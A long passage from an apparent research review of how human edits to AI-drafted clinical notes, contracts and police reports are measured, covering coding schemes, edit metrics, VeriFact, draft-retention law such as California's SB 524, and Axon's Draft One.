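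The sample excluded unedited notes, so these percentages are not error rates for the hospital's drafts. They are not shares of notes either, because a heavily edited note contributes many units while a lightly edited note may contribute only one. Clinicians who edit a lot therefore have more influence on the totals.

The two vendors' results are hard to compare because their scribes drafted different mixes of notes. Medication edits appeared in 32.2% of the units from the first vendor's drafts and 22.1% of those from the second's. But assessments and plans, where doctors record treatment, made up 49% of the first vendor's sections and 35% of the second's. The first vendor's notes also came far more often from rheumatology and internal medicine, which manage many long-term prescriptions. The researchers present the vendor figures only as description.

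### What a medication code leaves out

The medication code covers any edit that adds, removes or modifies information about a drug. The change to "Keppra 500 mg BID" replaced a meaningless amount of an epilepsy drug with a usable dose. Other clinicians changed "Lexapro" to "escitalopram", the generic name for the same antidepressant, or removed a drug that was unrelated to the current plan. The code doesn't record severity, so it can apply to anything from a stylistic edit to the removal of a dangerous error.

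The terminology codes have the opposite problem, because they can treat a change in meaning as a change in wording. The codebook gives "pain" to "myalgia" as an example of an edit that preserves meaning, but myalgia is muscle pain, so the new word would be wrong for a patient with sore joints. Guo and colleagues also describe a clinician replacing "a disintegrating disc" with "a bulging disc" as a shift from lay language to standard terms. These are different findings, and if the scan showed a bulge, the edit corrected a factual error.

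A coder would have needed the scan report to know, but the Irvine team worked only from the stored pairs. Seven of the eight coders were PhD students and the eighth was an MD-PhD student. All had experience in health informatics research, which is probably enough to recognise a drug or a test. Judging whether a changed dose could have harmed the patient takes more clinical training. An edit on a clinical topic is therefore not necessarily a substantive correction, and the 27.3% is not a rate of medication errors.

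*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) classifies edits by what they did instead of by topic. Nine eye surgeons in India answered patients' questions about cataract surgery, partly by revising AI drafts. The researchers counted 63 deletions of redundant detail, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content (19% of the total) and 9 rewordings. One surgeon deleted a sentence that said medications used during surgery might cause drowsiness. The Irvine codebook would probably class this as a medication edit, but Sharma and colleagues give it as an example of cutting unnecessary detail.

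This approach comes closer to identifying corrections, but the categories can overlap. One draft told patients that surgeons do not put a needle into the eye. One surgeon rewrote the sentence to say that surgeons do use needles, while another told the software to remove it. Both edits removed the same false statement, but a diff would show the first as a replacement and the second as a deletion.

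Coding edits also misses cases where the reviewer disagrees with the draft but doesn't change it. A surgeon in the study left in advice that patients could wash their hair one week after surgery, although he would have said two, explaining that the advice was "not completely wrong."

### Clinical, grounded and global edits

Jeong and colleagues, at Abridge and Carnegie Mellon University, propose a taxonomy that classifies each edit using up to three questions. To build it, they had a language model describe the apparent intent behind edits to the assessment and plan in the Abridge corpus, grouped the descriptions with software, and combined the resulting patterns with earlier work, including the Irvine study.

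| Axis | Question | How often experts agreed unanimously |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | Does the edit change clinical content? | 84% (21 of 25 edits) |
| Grounded or ungrounded | Does the information given to the model support the change? | 63% to 65% of claims |
| Global or personal | Would clinicians generally make this edit, or is it a local preference? | 64% (16 of 25 edits) |

The second question applies only to clinical edits. These also have five subtypes, which separate many of the cases that a medication code combines:

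- Factual error correction changes a statement that conflicts with the model's source material.
- Omission correction adds relevant information that the draft lacks.
- Condensation removes correct but unnecessary information.
- Specificity adjustment replaces vague or lay wording with something more exact, such as "antibiotics" with "vancomycin".
- Confidence-level adjustment makes a statement more or less certain.

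The taxonomy also uses a different unit, the atomic edit, which Jeong and colleagues define as the smallest change with a single intention. If a doctor corrects both the dose and the return date in the metformin line, that is one unit under Irvine's rule and two under theirs. If a doctor changes "left" to "right" in three widely separated sentences, Irvine's rule gives three units and theirs gives one. Atomic edits fit the way people revise, but identifying them requires guessing at the doctor's reasons. In interviews at Irvine, Guo and colleagues heard reasons, such as an insurer's requirements, that a reader often couldn't infer from the text.

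To test the clinical and global axes, three nurse practitioners with hospital experience labelled each of 25 edits. All three agreed on whether an edit was global or personal for 64% of edits. With only two labels to choose from, one of the three pairs must have agreed on each remaining edit, so the average pair agreed on about 76% (64% + 36% ÷ 3), ignoring any "unsure" answers. If the experts used both labels equally often, kappa would be about 0.52, close to Irvine's average. The same calculation gives about 0.79 for clinical or non-clinical.

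The test covered only 25 edits, so the true rate of unanimity on the global axis could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 80%. The edits were also simulated by a language model, which rewrote AI drafts to match summaries by real clinicians. The researchers deliberately included many unusual combinations, such as non-clinical edits that most clinicians would make, and these may be harder to label than everyday edits.

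The figures for the grounded axis come from another project, in which clinicians compared individual claims in hospital summaries with the patients' earlier notes. These clinicians were unanimous about as rarely as those on the global axis, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The clinicians could label a claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", so some of their disagreements may have been between the last two labels, both of which mean that the notes didn't support the claim.

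Disagreement about the global axis is harder to resolve because an expert who reads one edit has to guess what other clinicians would do. A more direct test would be to give the same draft to ten clinicians and count how many make the edit. For now, Jeong and colleagues treat this axis as the noisiest of the three in the output of their automatic tagger, which is based on the taxonomy.

### Coding the metformin line

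The table applies both schemes to the three reviewers of the metformin line and to a fourth, Reviewer D, who noticed that 500 mg was wrong but misremembered the visit and typed 1,000 mg instead of 850 mg.

| Reviewer | Irvine codes | Three-way taxonomy | Dose in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, changed 500 to 850 | Medication | Clinical, grounded, global | Right |
| B, rewrote in shorthand | Abbreviation | Non-clinical, personal | Wrong |
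| C, changed nothing | None | None | Wrong |
| D, changed 500 to 1,000 | Medication | Clinical, ungrounded | Wrong |

Both schemes separate A's edit from B's, which edit distance can't do. The Irvine codes give A and D the same label, although only A's note is right. The three-way taxonomy involves a check against the source, so it separates A from D. But D doesn't fit well on its last axis, because a slip is neither an improvement most clinicians would make nor a personal preference.

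Even A's label depends on the transcript given to the model. If the transcript contains 850 and the model wrote 500, A's edit is grounded. If a speech recognition error put 500 in the transcript, the same edit is ungrounded, although it is still correct. This makes sense for Jeong and colleagues, who want to decide what a model could learn from an edit. But a hospital that counted only grounded edits as corrections would miss the errors that speech recognition caused.

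### Adding the source and the harm

To identify substantive corrections, a coding scheme needs at least a comparison with the source and a rating of harm. The coder compares both the draft and the final version with the recording, the chart or other evidence of what happened. A's edit changes a wrong dose to the right one, so it is a correction. D's edit replaces one error with another, and B's leaves the error in place. If the draft was already right and the edit keeps its meaning, the edit is stylistic. The coder also needs a "cannot tell" option for cases like an examination finding that the doctor never spoke aloud.

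A coder needs the harm rating to distinguish a restored drug allergy from a restored detail that most doctors would have left out, or a wrong dose from a wrong date for a minor appointment. The coder should rate the harm that could have resulted if the draft's version had stayed in the record. The 0-to-5 scale in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* would work for this. Since severity is partly a matter of opinion, two clinicians should rate each case independently and report their agreement.

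Researchers already use both elements to assess drafts. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a doctor graded AI summaries while listening to the recordings, and a separate score measured the severity of errors. The same checks on pairs of drafts and final versions would show which errors the reviewer fixed. The coder would also have to check unedited statements, or they would miss C's retained error. The audit in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* started with errors in the drafts, so it caught the invented splint that the physician had left in.

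The main obstacle is the time it takes. The nurse practitioners who labelled edits for Jeong and colleagues needed 22.5 hours for 75 judgements, or 18 minutes each. At that pace, one expert would need about 214 hours for Irvine's 713 units, and checking recordings could take longer. The work also has to happen before the hospital deletes the audio.

Less specialised coders could reduce clinicians' workload by picking out the edits that involve drugs, tests or diagnoses and passing them to a clinician with access to the source. The clinician should also get a random sample of the remaining edits, because an edit like "disintegrating" to "bulging" might otherwise be mistaken for a change of terminology.

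## Edits to legal documents and police reports

An edit to a legal document is legally significant if it changes what someone must do, pay or prove, or what they may do. This includes any change to a party, duty, right, amount, date, condition, factual allegation or authority (such as the statute or case a lawyer relies on). Coders apply an equivalent test to clinical documents, judging whether an edit could have affected a patient.

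### One word or nineteen

Suppose that an AI drafts this clause for a contract of sale:

"The Seller shall refund the price within 30 days of delivery if the goods are late and damaged."

| Edit | Word edits | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| "shall" to "may" | 1 | The refund becomes the seller's choice |
| "and" to "or" | 1 | Late goods in perfect condition now qualify |
| "30" to "90" | 1 | The seller has 60 more days to pay |
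| "If the goods are late and damaged, the Seller must pay back the price no more than 30 days after delivery." | 19 | None |

The full rewrite of the 18-word draft takes 19 word edits, ignoring capitals and punctuation, but doesn't change either party's legal position. Each of the one-word edits could decide a lawsuit.

Legal effect also depends on text elsewhere in the document. If the contract defines the capitalized term "Goods" to exclude spare parts, changing "goods" to "Goods" removes the buyer's right to a refund for a spare part. The count in the table would not include that edit because it treats capital and lowercase letters as the same.

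A legally significant edit, such as changing 30 days to 90, might fix a drafting error, record a new concession by the client, or introduce a mistake. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for recording work shared between people and AI agents, gives an invented example in which a junior lawyer working with an AI assistant approves a contract that caps liability at 12 months' fees. A partner raises the cap to 24 months because the firm's policy requires it for this client. The proposed record stores the old and new values, the partner's reason and a tag showing that the liability cap changed. A coder comparing only the two texts could see that the edit mattered, but not that the original cap would have been acceptable for other clients.

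### What contract research covers

Few published studies compare AI legal drafts with lawyers' final versions, and none of the contract research described here does. Confidentiality is probably part of the reason. Law firms can't easily share client documents, and their drafts are often privileged, so an opponent can't demand to see them. The closest evidence comes from tests of AI models and from revisions made during negotiations.

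*Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) classifies revisions by whether a company could accept them. The researchers had 24 labeled example revisions and 20 contracts that the company had already negotiated. In those contracts, they labeled a provision unacceptable if someone had edited it, and acceptable if it differed from the template but nobody had edited it. The full dataset has 287 acceptable revisions and 143 unacceptable ones.

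The rule is accurate only if lawyers catch every problem and edit nothing else. The Catalan scribe study relied on the same assumption about clinicians. A harmless provision that a lawyer merely polished would count as "unacceptable", so the 143 is not a count of harmful changes. Because a rule assigned these labels, there is no agreement between coders to report, whereas the clinical codes have kappa scores.

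The review *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) reports that legal professionals often find it hard to identify and understand departures from a template, so lawyers may not catch every problem.

*RCBSF* (2026) has more useful categories, although it tests contract-revision software rather than lawyers. It distinguishes two errors, changing a clause that posed no risk and trying but failing to fix a real risk. The full system had a rate of 4.23% for the first error and 7.35% for the second. Withholding the evidence identifying the risky text raised the first rate to 18.68%, and withholding the suggested fix raised the second to 19.86%. A study of lawyers could use both categories, but within the first it would have to separate edits that only reword a sound clause, which are usually harmless, from edits that change the clause's effect.

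Another approach is to insert known problems into sound clauses. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a model for Japanese law and uses this method to create training material for which the right answer is known in advance. It adds 26 kinds of one-sided term to 322 clauses, such as unlimited liability for one side and payment terms longer than 60 days. On a separate test of 93 review items, one version of the model covered only 24% of the points on a checklist based on official commentary, as graded by another AI model. The same version scored 83% at turning a list of agreed terms into a contract.

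These results are for a model, and lawyers may do much better. Researchers could test lawyers the same way, by planting known problems in AI drafts and counting how many remain in the lawyers' final versions. No client would have to release a confidential draft.

### How Draft One writes a police report

The main obstacle to measuring edits to police reports has been that nobody kept the AI draft. The best-known drafting product is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells Tasers and body cameras. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how it works. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. The officer then selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length. The standard length is 300 to 500 words.

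Before the software drafts the report, the officer can type or dictate more details, partly in answer to questions the software generates from the transcript. A language model combines this material into a narrative and leaves an "[INSERT]" placeholder wherever the audio lacks necessary information. The officer puts the draft into an editor, revises it, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and submits it or copies it into the department's own records system.

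The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives two examples of why an officer's edits to a Draft One report could matter. A suspect may say "yeah" only to show they are listening, and the draft could present it as agreement or even a confession. A report may also state that someone "made a threatening gesture", which could be the officer's observation or the model's guess from the audio, since Draft One doesn't process the video. Either allegation could affect a criminal charge, but correcting it might take only two or three words.

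### The missing first draft

EFF reported in 2025 that Draft One did not save its first draft or any later version. If an officer copied the text into another system and closed the browser tab, the draft was gone. An Axon product manager said the company designed it this way because it did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. The audit log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not the officer's edits.

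Without the AI draft, nobody can calculate an edit distance or a retained-text ratio, or count the reports that officers filed unedited. Running the recording through Draft One again wouldn't reliably recover it, because the model could word the report differently. Axon also doesn't store the details that the officer typed or dictated beforehand, so an auditor couldn't reproduce the original input.

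Some police departments couldn't even count their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list reports written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months, but only because each one contained a disclosure that staff could search for.

The software can measure editing while the officer is still working. An agency can require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words before submitting a report, or just show a warning if they haven't. Moving or deleting words counts towards the total, so an officer who has to change 10% of a 400-word draft might meet the requirement by moving a 40-word paragraph. The audit entries that Axon describes don't include the percentage reached, so this measurement is of little use to outside researchers.

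Axon's guide also describes a feature, planned for release in December 2025, that lets US agencies keep the original draft. It is off by default. When an agency turns it on, Axon saves the text as it was before the officer inserted it into the editor, but none of the edited versions. A researcher can then compare that text with the signed report, with some complications:

- An officer can ask for a shorter draft or add details before inserting the text. There are then two AI drafts, and Axon's definition of the original doesn't clearly settle which one counts.
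- Officers can't submit a report that still contains a placeholder. Any draft with one needs at least one edit, so the unedited share will be low however carelessly officers review.
- Some agencies add a header or footer after the software saves the draft, which an auditor has to remove, as with the disclosure lines in replies to patients.

Comparing a saved AI draft with the final report shows what the officer changed, but not what the officer contributed before the AI generated the draft. If an officer dictates "he reached for his waistband" beforehand, the statement will appear in the AI's text even though the officer supplied it. The audit log records whether the officer used narration, but not what they said.

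Axon is building a feature that learns from comparing drafts with final reports. According to Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case*, the feature extracts an agency's preferred style and keeps only rules that appear in more than 60% of the draft-report pairs. This filter should keep a preference for "vehicle" over "car" and discard a correction to one suspect's words. Axon deletes its copies of the pairs within six hours, so the process leaves no archive for measuring corrections.

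### What California requires agencies to keep

California's SB 524, passed in October 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under *Penal Code section 13663*, a police agency must keep the first draft of any AI-assisted report for as long as it keeps the official report. The statute defines the first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The agency must also keep an audit trail for the same period, and the officer must sign the report to verify that its facts are true.

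| Record | Required by section 13663? | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| First AI draft | Yes | What changed before signing |
| Name of the person who used the AI | Yes | Whose report it was |
| Which recordings the AI used | Yes | Where to check disputed facts |
| Versions between first draft and final report | No | The order of the edits |
| Name of the person who made each edit | No | Whether an officer or a supervisor made it |
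| Notes the officer gave the AI | No | Which facts in the draft came from the officer |

The bill originally required agencies to keep every draft (CalMatters, 2025). An earlier version printed in *SB 524*, an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), would have required the audit trail to identify anyone who changed a report. The enacted version requires enough records to calculate any of the text-based measures, but not enough to show who made an edit when several people worked on the report.

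The section requires the agency to identify the recordings but not to keep them as long as the report. If other rules let the agency delete the footage first, no one can check edits against it, as with deleted recordings of medical visits. Drafts can be lost too, because Axon lets agencies delete them automatically along with the footage. Axon advises against this setting for agencies that must keep reports longer than evidence.

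The available comparisons do not show other states adopting a draft-retention rule like California's. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) compares AI laws affecting police in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah, and describes such a rule only for California. Utah's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a disclaimer on AI-assisted reports, and the author must certify that they checked the report for accuracy.

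A second Utah bill, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have made agencies publish whether they required a minimum amount of human editing. It passed the state Senate 28 to 0, but the House struck its enacting clause on March 6, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, and it did not become law. New York legislators were still considering rules for police use of AI on November 30 (Wooten, 2026, *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*).

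### The dispute over keeping drafts

The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored SB 524, argued that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on police reports when filing charges. Defence lawyers and courts therefore need a way to judge how reliable an AI-assisted report is. EFF adds that if a signed report contains a false statement, an officer could blame the software, and nobody could disprove that claim without the draft. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, avoided the problem by refusing all narratives written with AI assistance.

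Saved drafts could also reveal patterns across many reports. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) warns that a company selling both police equipment and report-writing software has an interest in how reports describe its equipment. This warning is about incentives and isn't evidence that any company has distorted a report. If one did, saved drafts might show officers repeatedly adding the same missing details.

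The Peace Officers Research Association of California objected to the cost of storage, training and administration. Storage is the weakest part of this objection, because a 500-word draft takes up a few kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the space needed for the video it came from. The association also objected to keeping "all drafts", although the bill had by then been narrowed to the first draft. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025) cites an estimate that statewide costs could exceed $150,000 across about 600 agencies; a total of $150,000 would be about $250 per agency. On the other side, the public defenders told legislators that Draft One already had everything the bill required and that agencies only needed to adjust its settings. EFF's findings show that they were wrong about first drafts, and Axon had to build a feature to keep them.

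Privilege is a weaker argument for police than for law firms, because an officer's report isn't normally confidential advice between a lawyer and a client. US prosecutors also have a constitutional duty to disclose important evidence that favours the defence. A first draft that contradicts the signed report could qualify, so keeping drafts may well create more work for prosecutors. The main benefit of the rule for defendants is that they could see such drafts.

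Misreading a draft is a more serious risk. If the software transcribes "I hadn't been drinking" as "I had been drinking" and the officer corrects it, a lawyer who compares the two texts could claim that the officer changed the story. Section 13663 provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, which should make it harder to present the AI's error as the officer's earlier account. The lawyer can still ask why the text changed, and the officer can best answer by pointing to the recording. The police association feared a similar misreading of the record-keeping, in which people would take an honest mistake in retaining drafts for deliberate misconduct.

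## Separating changes of meaning from rewording by computer

Experts take 18 minutes per judgement, so they can't classify the edits in every note a hospital produces. Software can compare every draft with its final version, but it has to distinguish a changed dose from a changed abbreviation. To do this, researchers have compared the overall meaning of the two texts, looked up terms in a dictionary, tested individual claims, and had a language model label each edit.

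### Comparing vectors

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. To compare a draft with its final version, software calculates the cosine of the angle between their vectors, a and b:

cos θ = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |a| is the length of vector a, or the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Subtracting this from 1 gives a semantic change of 0.04, or 4%.

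In the NYU comparison of hospital courses, Small and colleagues calculated semantic change with BioClinicalBERT, a model trained on nearly 2 million clinical notes. Residents' edits changed the AI texts by an average of 2.4% and the physicians' texts by 4.9%, a statistically significant difference. The score measures an angle, although the researchers describe it as the percentage of the original meaning that editing altered. A score of 2.4% corresponds to about 13 degrees and 4.9% to about 18.

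For small angles, the score grows with the square of the angle, so twice the score means an angle only about 1.4 times as large. The residents also edited a share of the physicians' text that was 1.4 times as large (44.8% of characters against 31.5%). One would expect this match if the semantic score mostly reflected the amount of editing, though two averages can also match by coincidence.

Changing a dose from 500 mg to 850 mg can leave the vector for a whole document almost unchanged. One common method averages the vectors of all the words, and in a 280-word note the dose is only one of them. Suppose that each word's vector has a length of 1 and the average has a length of 0.5. Even if the new dose's vector pointed in exactly the opposite direction to the old one's, the average would move by only 2/280. That would turn the document's vector by less than one degree, a semantic change of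 about 0.01%.

The real figure would probably be lower, because 500 and 850 are both numbers that appear before "mg" and models tend to give such words similar vectors. The calculation is approximate, since models like BioClinicalBERT also adjust each word's vector based on the words around it.

Small and colleagues explain the score with the example that notes about pneumonia and influenza are more similar than notes about pneumonia and knee replacement. Those notes differ in topic, but "Continue tacrolimus" and "Stop tacrolimus" have the same topic and would probably score as similar even though they give opposite instructions.

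On the metformin line, Reviewer C's untouched draft scores exactly 0, and Reviewer A's corrected dose should score just above 0. Reviewer B's shorthand would probably score highest, because B replaced or deleted 8 of the 11 words. Comparing single sentences instead of whole notes would give the dose more weight but probably wouldn't change that order. Guo and colleagues object more broadly that embedding scores and word-overlap scores typically give one total per note and don't show what content changed.

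### Looking up terms

A dictionary method searches the AI draft and the reviewed version for each term on a list, then reports which terms were removed, which were added, and sometimes which replaced which. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this method at the University of California, Irvine, to find where clinicians had replaced everyday words with professional ones (*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*).

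The dictionary had 71,386 pairs of everyday and clinical terms, such as "high blood pressure" and "hypertension". The software counted a substitution only if the everyday term appeared in the draft but not in the final section, and the matching clinical term appeared in the final section but not in the draft. It found 7,576 substitutions in 71,173 note sections, and 5.8% of the sections had at least one.

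The paper reports that, of the everyday terms clinicians deleted, 1.2% were replaced with their listed equivalents. Its counts for the four types of section add up to about 1.02 million deletions, which would make the share 0.7%.

Everyday terms fell by 28.1% between draft and final version, and clinical terms fell by 29.1%, so clinicians were mostly making the notes shorter. Requiring a matched pair prevents the drop in everyday terms from being misread as a move towards professional language. Cho and colleagues conclude that editing consistently shifts notes towards clinical terminology, but the totals don't support this, and the confirmed substitutions are a very small part of the editing.

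Many of those substitutions are also unimportant. Frequent pairs include "therapy" to "treatment", in 99 sections, and "medication" to "drug", in 96. The researchers removed trivial pairs and pairs that seldom recurred, which left 1,156 of the 7,576 substitutions. But some of the pairs they present as representative change the meaning. If a reviewer replaces "flu shot" with "vaccine", the note no longer records which vaccine the patient had.

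The rule can also miscount because it applies to whole sections. If a doctor deletes a sentence about physical therapy and adds one about treatment for an infection, the software may record that "treatment" replaced "therapy". If the draft mentions high blood pressure twice and the doctor changes only one mention to "hypertension", the software records nothing.

This dictionary would miss A's correction, since 500 and 850 are not medical terms. It would detect B's "BID" only if it paired that abbreviation with "twice daily". For safety monitoring, a short list of rules might work better than a large dictionary. The rules could flag every changed number or unit, every added or deleted "no" or "not", and every switch between left and right. They would catch A's edit, and they would ignore most of B's if they treated "two" and "2" as the same number.

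### Measuring changes in certainty

A dictionary can also record the direction of a change. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* used a list of 536 hedging terms. Three reviewers labelled each term as making a statement more certain, less certain or neither. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.72.

The software matched sentences in the draft to sentences in the final version, using a similarity score out of 100. It treated pairs scoring 97 or more as unchanged, pairs scoring from 75 up to 97 as replacements, and unmatched sentences as deleted or inserted. It then ran a word-level diff on each replacement to find the altered words, and searched those words for hedges.

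Of the 62,811 note sections, 3,440 became less certain and 2,516 more certain. The changed passages contained 6,990 hedges before editing and 10,381 after. The study concludes that clinicians tend to add uncertainty, which fits what clinicians at Irvine said in interviews.

The counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the replaced text also grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. The rate of hedging barely changed, from about 2.9 hedges per 100 words before editing to 3.0 after. The list also has 386 terms for uncertainty and only 46 for certainty, so extra text of any kind is more likely to count as a move towards doubt.

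Some of the terms also don't reliably indicate a change of meaning. The most frequent replacement, "likely" to "possibly", does change what a note claims. But the second most frequent was "or" to "if", and 8 of the 10 most frequent replacements involved one of those two words. Many of these are probably just grammatical changes.

Reusing the matching step to look for wrong doses would be risky. If the similarity score is based on characters, changing 500 to 850 in a 100-character sentence leaves the sentence 98% similar, so the software would treat it as unchanged. B's rewrite of the metformin line is only 47% similar to the draft, so the software would count it as one sentence deleted and another inserted.

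### Combining three distances

*A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation* (Garcia-Agundez and colleagues, 2026) uses lexical, semantic and clinical distances together. According to Jeong and colleagues, the framework tracks whether clinically meaningful edits are present but doesn't identify what changed. Yazdany of UCSF, a co-author, cites the work in workshop slides that treat the history of the present illness separately from the assessment and plan.

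Several distances are more useful than one because the same edit can score high on one and low on another. B's shorthand should have a large lexical distance and a small clinical one. A's correction should have a tiny lexical distance, with a larger clinical distance if the clinical measure responds to doses. If a hospital saw lexical distance fall while clinical distance held steady, it could reasonably suspect that doctors had stopped polishing the wording but were still changing the clinical content.

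The three distances don't measure whether a reviewer's change is correct. Reviewer D, who changed 500 mg to 1,000 mg by mistake, would score about the same as Reviewer A on all three.

### Testing claims against the other version

One statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first should also accept the second. An entailment model takes two statements and classifies the first as entailing the second, contradicting it or doing neither. To compare a draft with its final version, software splits both into single claims and uses the model to test each claim against the other version.

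The metformin draft contains four claims: the patient should continue metformin, each dose is 500 mg, the patient takes it twice a day, and the patient should return in two weeks. A's version contradicts the claim about the dose and keeps the other three. B's version keeps all four, if the model interprets "BID" and "RTC" correctly. This method should therefore distinguish a changed dose from a reworded line.

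The test has to run in both directions. If a reviewer changed "the patient takes 500 mg of metformin" to "the patient takes metformin", the final version would still follow from the draft. Only testing whether the draft follows from the final version would reveal the missing dose.

Splitting the text is a common point of failure, and any claim a language model leaves out at this stage is never tested. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan et al., 2025) compared how language models break clinical notes into facts. Gemini's facts were highly relevant and correct, while Llama-3 produced fewer facts and was inconsistent.

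*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model splitting a summary into claims incorrectly. The summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said they had found no sign of various conditions, including an infection around the eye. The model turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound can't detect.

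Instructions such as "Continue metformin" are also hard to check because, strictly speaking, a command is neither true nor false. When Chung and colleagues split human-written hospital courses into sentences, 19.8% were commands, questions, fragments or statements too vague to check. Having a language model rewrite the text as simple claims reduced this share to 0.4%.

### Testing claims against the source

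Comparing the final version with the draft shows whether the meaning changed. Checking whether the dose is right requires comparing the final version with the recording, in which the doctor said 850 mg.

| Reviewer | Dose in the final version | Compared with the draft | Compared with the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 850 mg | Changed | Right |
| B | 500 mg | Same | Wrong |
| C | 500 mg | Same | Wrong |
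| D | 1,000 mg | Changed | Wrong |

Only a comparison with the recording distinguishes A from D. The draft is also needed to show that B and C kept an error from it, while D introduced a new one.

VeriFact automates the check for text about hospital patients, using the rest of the patient's record as the source. It splits both the text and the record into sentences or single claims. For each claim in the text, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts from the record, and a language model labels the claim "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed" and gives a reason. For example, in one AI summary, a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the claim "Not Supported".

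To test the system, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from hospital courses for 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements. The table gives the results for AI-written text.

| Unit | VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' consensus | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
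|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) cites a figure of 93.2% from the version published in the journal NEJM AI. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at checking facts against a record. The comparison favors the software, because agreeing with a consensus is easier than agreeing with one other person. If pairs of clinicians agree on 88.5% of claims, the average clinician should agree with the majority on roughly 94%. The same calculation gives about 92% for sentences. By that standard, VeriFact is level with clinicians on sentences and somewhat behind on single claims, although clinicians have an advantage because their own votes count toward the consensus.

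Clinicians agreed much less on possible errors. When at least one of the three chose "Not Supported", they agreed with each other only 31% to 34% of the time, about the rate that results when one objects and the other two don't. Selecting disputed statements is bound to lower agreement, but these are the statements a reviewer is supposed to catch, and a high overall score can come largely from the many statements that are plainly true.

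VeriFact also does worse on text written by people. It agreed with the consensus on 79.2% of single claims in human-written hospital courses, even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. Clinicians write down things they learned at the bedside or on other wards, which the test records, mostly from intensive care, didn't include. Chung and colleagues expect agreement to fall from 88.8% towards 79.2% as people edit an AI draft. The check would then be less reliable for the signed document than for the draft, and a hospital could mistake the difference for a change in the document's accuracy.

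VeriFact has two other limits for measuring review. It tests only what the text contains, so it can't detect omissions, and it treats the record as true. If a patient's older notes list tacrolimus, the software could find support for "Continue tacrolimus" on the day the doctor and patient decided to stop it, so an ambient scribe's note needs to be checked against the visit itself.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited scribe notes this way. They ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, which produced 565 notes. Twelve rounds of searching found 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 were important enough to pursue. The researchers then had two AI models from different families try to refute each of these, and 618 remained. A hospital that counted every possible error would have reported 22 times as many.

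The share of notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the standard was. A hospital therefore has to keep the same standard when it compares drafts with final versions, or one month with the next. The audit did not include reviewers' edits. Running it on both the draft and the signed note from each visit would show how many errors the reviewer corrected, kept and added.

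### Labelling each edit with a language model

A language model can also label edits in place of a human coder. Jeong and colleagues built an edit tagger by giving GPT-5.5 the draft, the final version and the patient's earlier notes. The model lists every atomic edit and labels each one on the three axes of their taxonomy. A person can read and check this list, which is a large advantage over a single score.

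The researchers compared its labels with those of nurse practitioners and, for the grounded axis, with the clinicians' labels in the VeriFact dataset. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

| Label | Agreement with experts | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 75% (18 of 24 edits) | 55% to 88% |
| Grounded or ungrounded | 78% (117 of 150 edits) | 71% to 84% |
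| Global or personal | 52% (13 of 25 edits) | 34% to 70% |

The 78% is for edits to drafts by Gemma-3-4B-IT, one of the three models tested. The 52% is close to the 50% that random guessing would achieve if the two labels were equally common. Experts often disagreed with each other about the global axis, so a better model might not score much higher.

When clinical edits are uncommon, a tagger with a 75% agreement rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 200 of a hospital's 1,000 edits in a month are clinical and the tagger classifies three quarters of each kind correctly. It would flag 150 of the clinical edits and 200 of the 800 non-clinical ones, giving a monthly total of 350 instead of 200.

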